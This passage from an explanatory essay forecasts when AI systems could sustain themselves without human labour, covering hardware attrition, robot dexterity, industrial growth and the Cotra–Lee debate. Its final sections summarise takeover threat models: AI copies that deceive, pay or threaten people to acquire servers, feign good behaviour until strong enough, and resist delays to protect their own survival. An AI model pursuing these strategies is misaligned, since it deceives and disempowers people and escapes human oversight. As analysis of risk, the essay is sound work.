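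Suppose each of the 12,500 servers runs its own copy and one GPU failure disables a server. At a 9% loss rate, 125 servers would still be running after 6.4 years, and the last would fail after about 14 years on average. That is long enough for wear to matter, and the estimate assumes power and cooling for the whole period.

A small installation could avoid much of that problem. At a 9% failure rate, one server runs for an average of 17 months before a GPU fails. If an operator keeps ten more switched off in dry storage, and each starts when the previous one fails, the eleven would last about 15 years. The running server needs only 10 kilowatts, which solar panels and batteries could supply, and fans could cool it without water. The batteries would be near the end of their life by then, and dust or a worn fan could stop the installation much sooner. But it wouldn't need fuel deliveries or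 a grid connection, and every important part could have a spare already wired in.

Training needs thousands of GPUs to work together for weeks or months, so the same failures do more damage. A three-month run that started with 12,500 healthy servers and had no repairs would lose about 2,060 of them, or one in six. If software could spread the work over the rest, the run would take about 10% longer than on a cluster with no failures. On these figures, one unattended training run is possible if the power and cooling keep working. After two years without repairs, 24% of the servers would be left, and the same run would take more than four times as long, even if no more of them failed.

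## When AI might need no human labour

Even a careful stockpile runs out, after which an AI without people would need mines, chip plants and robots to work in them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the term *self-sufficient AI* population for AI systems plus the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them. If every human suddenly died, such a population could keep making copies of itself until it reached physical limits. Cotra thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

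To grow without human labour, rather than just keep existing machines running, AIs could at first make their software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips, build power stations, and find new materials when the old sources ran low. Closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a system can produce, would have to reach 100%, so a data centre that ran for ten years on stored spares would not qualify.

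Cotra prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because people can't agree on whether AGI already exists. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, met that definition. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine.

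Cotra's own milestone depends on what companies have built as well as what AI can do. An AI that could run every power station through robots would not count as self-sufficient while people still ran the stations. Cotra sees this requirement as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as fast as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs and nobody knows whether machines could replace them.

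### Two forecasts

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the ten-year forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026). Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases this mostly on years of writing about robots. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, and the company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still uncommon. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can to 100 million or more cheap, repairable humanoids.

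### Minds, bodies and hands

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main reason is their software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies also need to improve, especially the hands.

One way to test whether a robot's body is good enough for a job is to have a skilled person steer it by remote control. If the person can do the job, only the software is missing. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery by remote control. Amputees also farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. These examples show that crude hands can do a lot, though people chose the jobs to suit the tools.

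Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since the 1990s, is much less optimistic in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He notes that people who steer robots to demonstrate tasks usually get little feedback about force or touch. He quotes a colleague's guess, based on videos, that robots trained this way are precise only to within 1–3 cm, which is too coarse for plugging in a transceiver. Foxconn's cable-fitting robots must be far more accurate, but they have force sensors and handle only a few familiar parts.

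Brooks argues that AI learned speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record and process them. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman picks a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which train robots on video of people's hands, are collecting the wrong data. He thinks humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use.

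The woman did still light the match, and half a minute would be acceptable for a repair robot. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice. A reader of the essay suggested that infrared, ultrasound or other sensors could make up for missing touch, and Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. His argument therefore counts more against training robots that way than against dexterous robots in general.

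Brooks's point about durability is harder to answer. He says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work, so most factory robots still use two-jaw grippers or suction cups. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but factories' choice of grippers supports it.

An AI could also redesign the work so that robots don't need good hands. Binder argues that factories require dexterity because engineers designed them around people, and Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. NVIDIA's cable-free trays are one example of such redesign. Redesign is easier in a new factory than in an old mine or along thousands of kilometres of power line.

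### Wear, repair and numbers

Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals small cuts by itself, with a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has seized. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. By a rough calculation from these figures, a robot that failed every week would save about $5,000 between failures. It would pay for itself in a little over seven weeks if each repair cost $1,000, but would take 14 years if each cost $5,000.

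With no people left, wages wouldn't matter, but the robots would still have to repair and replace each other. Suppose a million robots each fail once a week, and other robots can fix 95% of the failures. The fleet would lose 2.6 million robots a year, so factories would have to build a million replacements every 20 weeks.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate, as forecasters do for solar panels, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production takes off, but said reliability is much harder to predict. Ten years ago, software from the driverless-taxi company Waymo handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

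The number of robots needed makes a large difference. If factories build 10,000 in the first year and double their output every year, the total after n years is:

total = 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

That gives about 10 million robots after ten years. The total reaches 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, if none wear out. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which this trend could supply in time for her forecast. Reaching Lee's 100 million to a billion would take too long.

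They also disagree about which machines to watch. Lee expects specialised robots, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, to do 95 to 99% of a job while a person carries the parts and fixes the robot. He would therefore see a rapid increase in humanoids as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would count any machine that takes over work in the AI supply chain. She would also like a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, and says that stagnation in general-purpose robotics over the next few years would lengthen her forecast for this route.

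### Knowledge nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because a shortage of chips makes it profitable, and that more capable AI will learn unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. The first answer weakens Lee's example, because AI could learn the work while the experts were still there. The second depends on how fast experiments give results. A wafer spends months in a chip plant, so an AI could wait that long to find out whether a new setting worked, although tests during production would catch some errors sooner.

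Lee also questions how much companies would gain by automating the remaining jobs, since chip plants have already automated most routine work. Respondents to the industry survey on maintaining chip-making machines expected automating preventive maintenance to take about eight years. If they are right, Cotra's ten-year forecast leaves little time to automate harder repairs or to extend the automation across the suppliers.

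### Rare jobs and people with earpieces

A modern economy also has many small jobs in awkward places. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre, crawl under buildings to connect it or work at a particular mine in Chile. Even if robots do 99% of the work at each site, a person has to be there to do the rest. If 1,000 neighbouring sites each need a person for 1% of the time, ten people can cover them. If the sites are spread across different countries and each needs someone within an hour, covering them takes about 1,000 people.

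Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. This may work for an economy with people in it, but not for a self-sufficient AI, which would have nobody to do the remaining task.

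Cotra therefore suggests a weaker milestone, in which an AI population relies on about 1,000 people who do unskilled manual work, wearing head-mounted cameras and taking instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, if people were willing. But he thinks the AI would need far more than 1,000 people, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to map the whole supply chain to find out. Nobody seems to have done so, which makes it hard to say how far either forecast is from coming true.

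### Microscopic machines

Cotra's forecast includes a second, much more speculative route, in which AI systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. In her January post, she imagines AI eventually running inside bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

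Bacteria show that something microscopic can feed, repair and copy itself without a factory. Nobody has shown that such a thing could run an AI model, and the repair particles that have mended circuits so far can't copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule out such a machine but thinks it could take decades to develop. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI could discover radically new technology much faster, and this disagreement explains part of the gap between the forecasts.

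### Asking language models

Hiroshi Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), a preprint on the Japanese server Jxiv, lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive in the physical world. Yamakawa had language models rate how hard each would be to achieve.

| Category | Technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and copying hardware | 7 | Self-repair, spare parts, self-replication |
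| Managing resources | 3 | Energy supply, obtaining materials |
| Recognition and sensing | 2 | Identifying objects, advanced sensors |
| Learning and adaptation | 4 | Learning by trial and error |
| Communication and cooperation | 5 | Exchanging data, ethical judgement |

Self-repair here means self-healing materials or small repair robots. The scale ran from 1, for problems researchers could solve within months or a few years, to 5, for problems that might take more than a century. Each model rated every technology under four conditions: with people helping on site, with people helping remotely, without people on Earth, and without people in space.

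Yamakawa ran the exercise three times with versions of ChatGPT and twice with Google's Gemini. In four of the five runs, the technologies became harder as human help decreased, and self-replication and obtaining resources were among the hardest. For AI alone on Earth, two of these four runs put many technologies a century or more away, and the other two put most of them several decades to a century away. Yamakawa concludes that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, and that human help could shorten this considerably.

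The second Gemini run, however, reversed the order. AI alone in space had the easiest task, with most technologies rated 2.5, or no more than a few decades away. If the same model can give opposite answers to the same question, its ratings are very weak evidence about the future. Agreement between the other runs isn't strong evidence either, because language models are trained on much of the same text. ChatGPT also helped to write the list, and one version had no training data from after September 2021. In the English translation of the ChatGPT prompt, the descriptions of the Earth and space conditions are identical, though the original Japanese may have been clearer.

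Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much, but argues that human forecasts can be equally weak. The list is still a useful reminder of how many abilities self-sufficiency requires, although an AI could make physical repairs, such as replacing a pump, without the three technologies that concern ethics.

### How fast automated industry could grow

Binder assumes that AI can already do all human work, then asks how fast industry could grow. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. In his calculation, robots and chips replace human labour, and the economy reinvests its output in more machines. Physical output then doubles about once a year, or in under two years when construction delays are included. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers.

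The start would be slower. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double from today's level and another two to double again. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years. But broad industry tables can hide bottlenecks. An economy with plenty of steel and motors would still stop making advanced chips if it couldn't build or repair ASML's chip-printing machines.

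Davidson and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, discuss even faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), with doubling times as short as a week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines assemble products with atomic precision. The last phase is as speculative as Cotra's bacteria-like machines.

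The weekly figure depends on growth that keeps accelerating. *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier piece on Forethought's argument, estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate also doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. All later doublings would fit within six years of the start. That would require an infinite number of robots, so some physical limit has to slow the growth before then. One reader objected that a factory running on solar power can't copy itself until its panels have produced enough energy to make the copy. With today's panels, that takes many months.

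*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to forecasts of this kind, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It finds that most are unlikely to be decisive and that explosive growth is plausible, but that high confidence isn't justified. The growth models don't show when self-sufficient AI will arrive, because they assume that machines can already do the work Cotra and Lee disagree about.

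### Would an AI need to keep people alive?

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI dependent on human labour would destroy itself by killing everyone, because people run the power plants and make the replacement parts. According to The Sociable, a report by RAND, an American research institute, says that to cause human extinction, an AI would need the aim of doing so, a reliable means of acting in the physical world, and a way to survive without human maintainers. Michael Vermeer of RAND argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people think. In Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the writer Gregory Stock suggests that an AI would keep people because they are useful.

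If AI depends on human labour, it has a reason to keep some people alive, but not necessarily to leave them in charge. If it needs tens of millions of workers, its survival depends on them and the people who feed and support them, but not on the rest of the world's eight billion people.

| What an AI might achieve | What it would need | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Seize control | Money, allies, weapons or control of key computers | People, perhaps following the AI's instructions |
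| Survive for some years without people | Power, cooling, spare parts and repair robots | Robots, until something essential runs out |
| Become self-sufficient | All of the above, plus mines, chip plants and robot factories | Robots |

An AI could seize control long before it became self-sufficient. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs without bodies might do it. He assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, so the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. The copies could earn money, then use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers and buy property for them. Most could behave well until they were strong enough to act together. Karnofsky offers this as an illustration and assumes that the AIs would want to overthrow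 humanity.

Payment is the easiest of these methods to imagine, because millions of people already do the necessary jobs for wages. A quartz miner doesn't need to know which AI will run on the chips. Coercing tens of millions of people across many countries would be much harder, but Cotra warns that a few thousand would be easier to coerce. Automation would therefore weaken people's leverage well before it removed the last human job.

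An AI could also keep people working while it built robots to replace them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the AI would have no reason to hurry, because once people had lost control they would probably never regain it. According to The Spectator, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe superintelligent AI would kill everyone, accept that it would probably need people at first and might manipulate them. For similar reasons, Cotra says developers shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place.

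Yamakawa suggests that people could deliberately delay the technologies that would make AI independent, to keep their bargaining power. He also warns that an AI intent on its own survival might resist, and that the delay could deepen the conflict. A delay would also be hard to enforce, because companies want robots to repair data centres, and those same robots would free an AI from its technicians.
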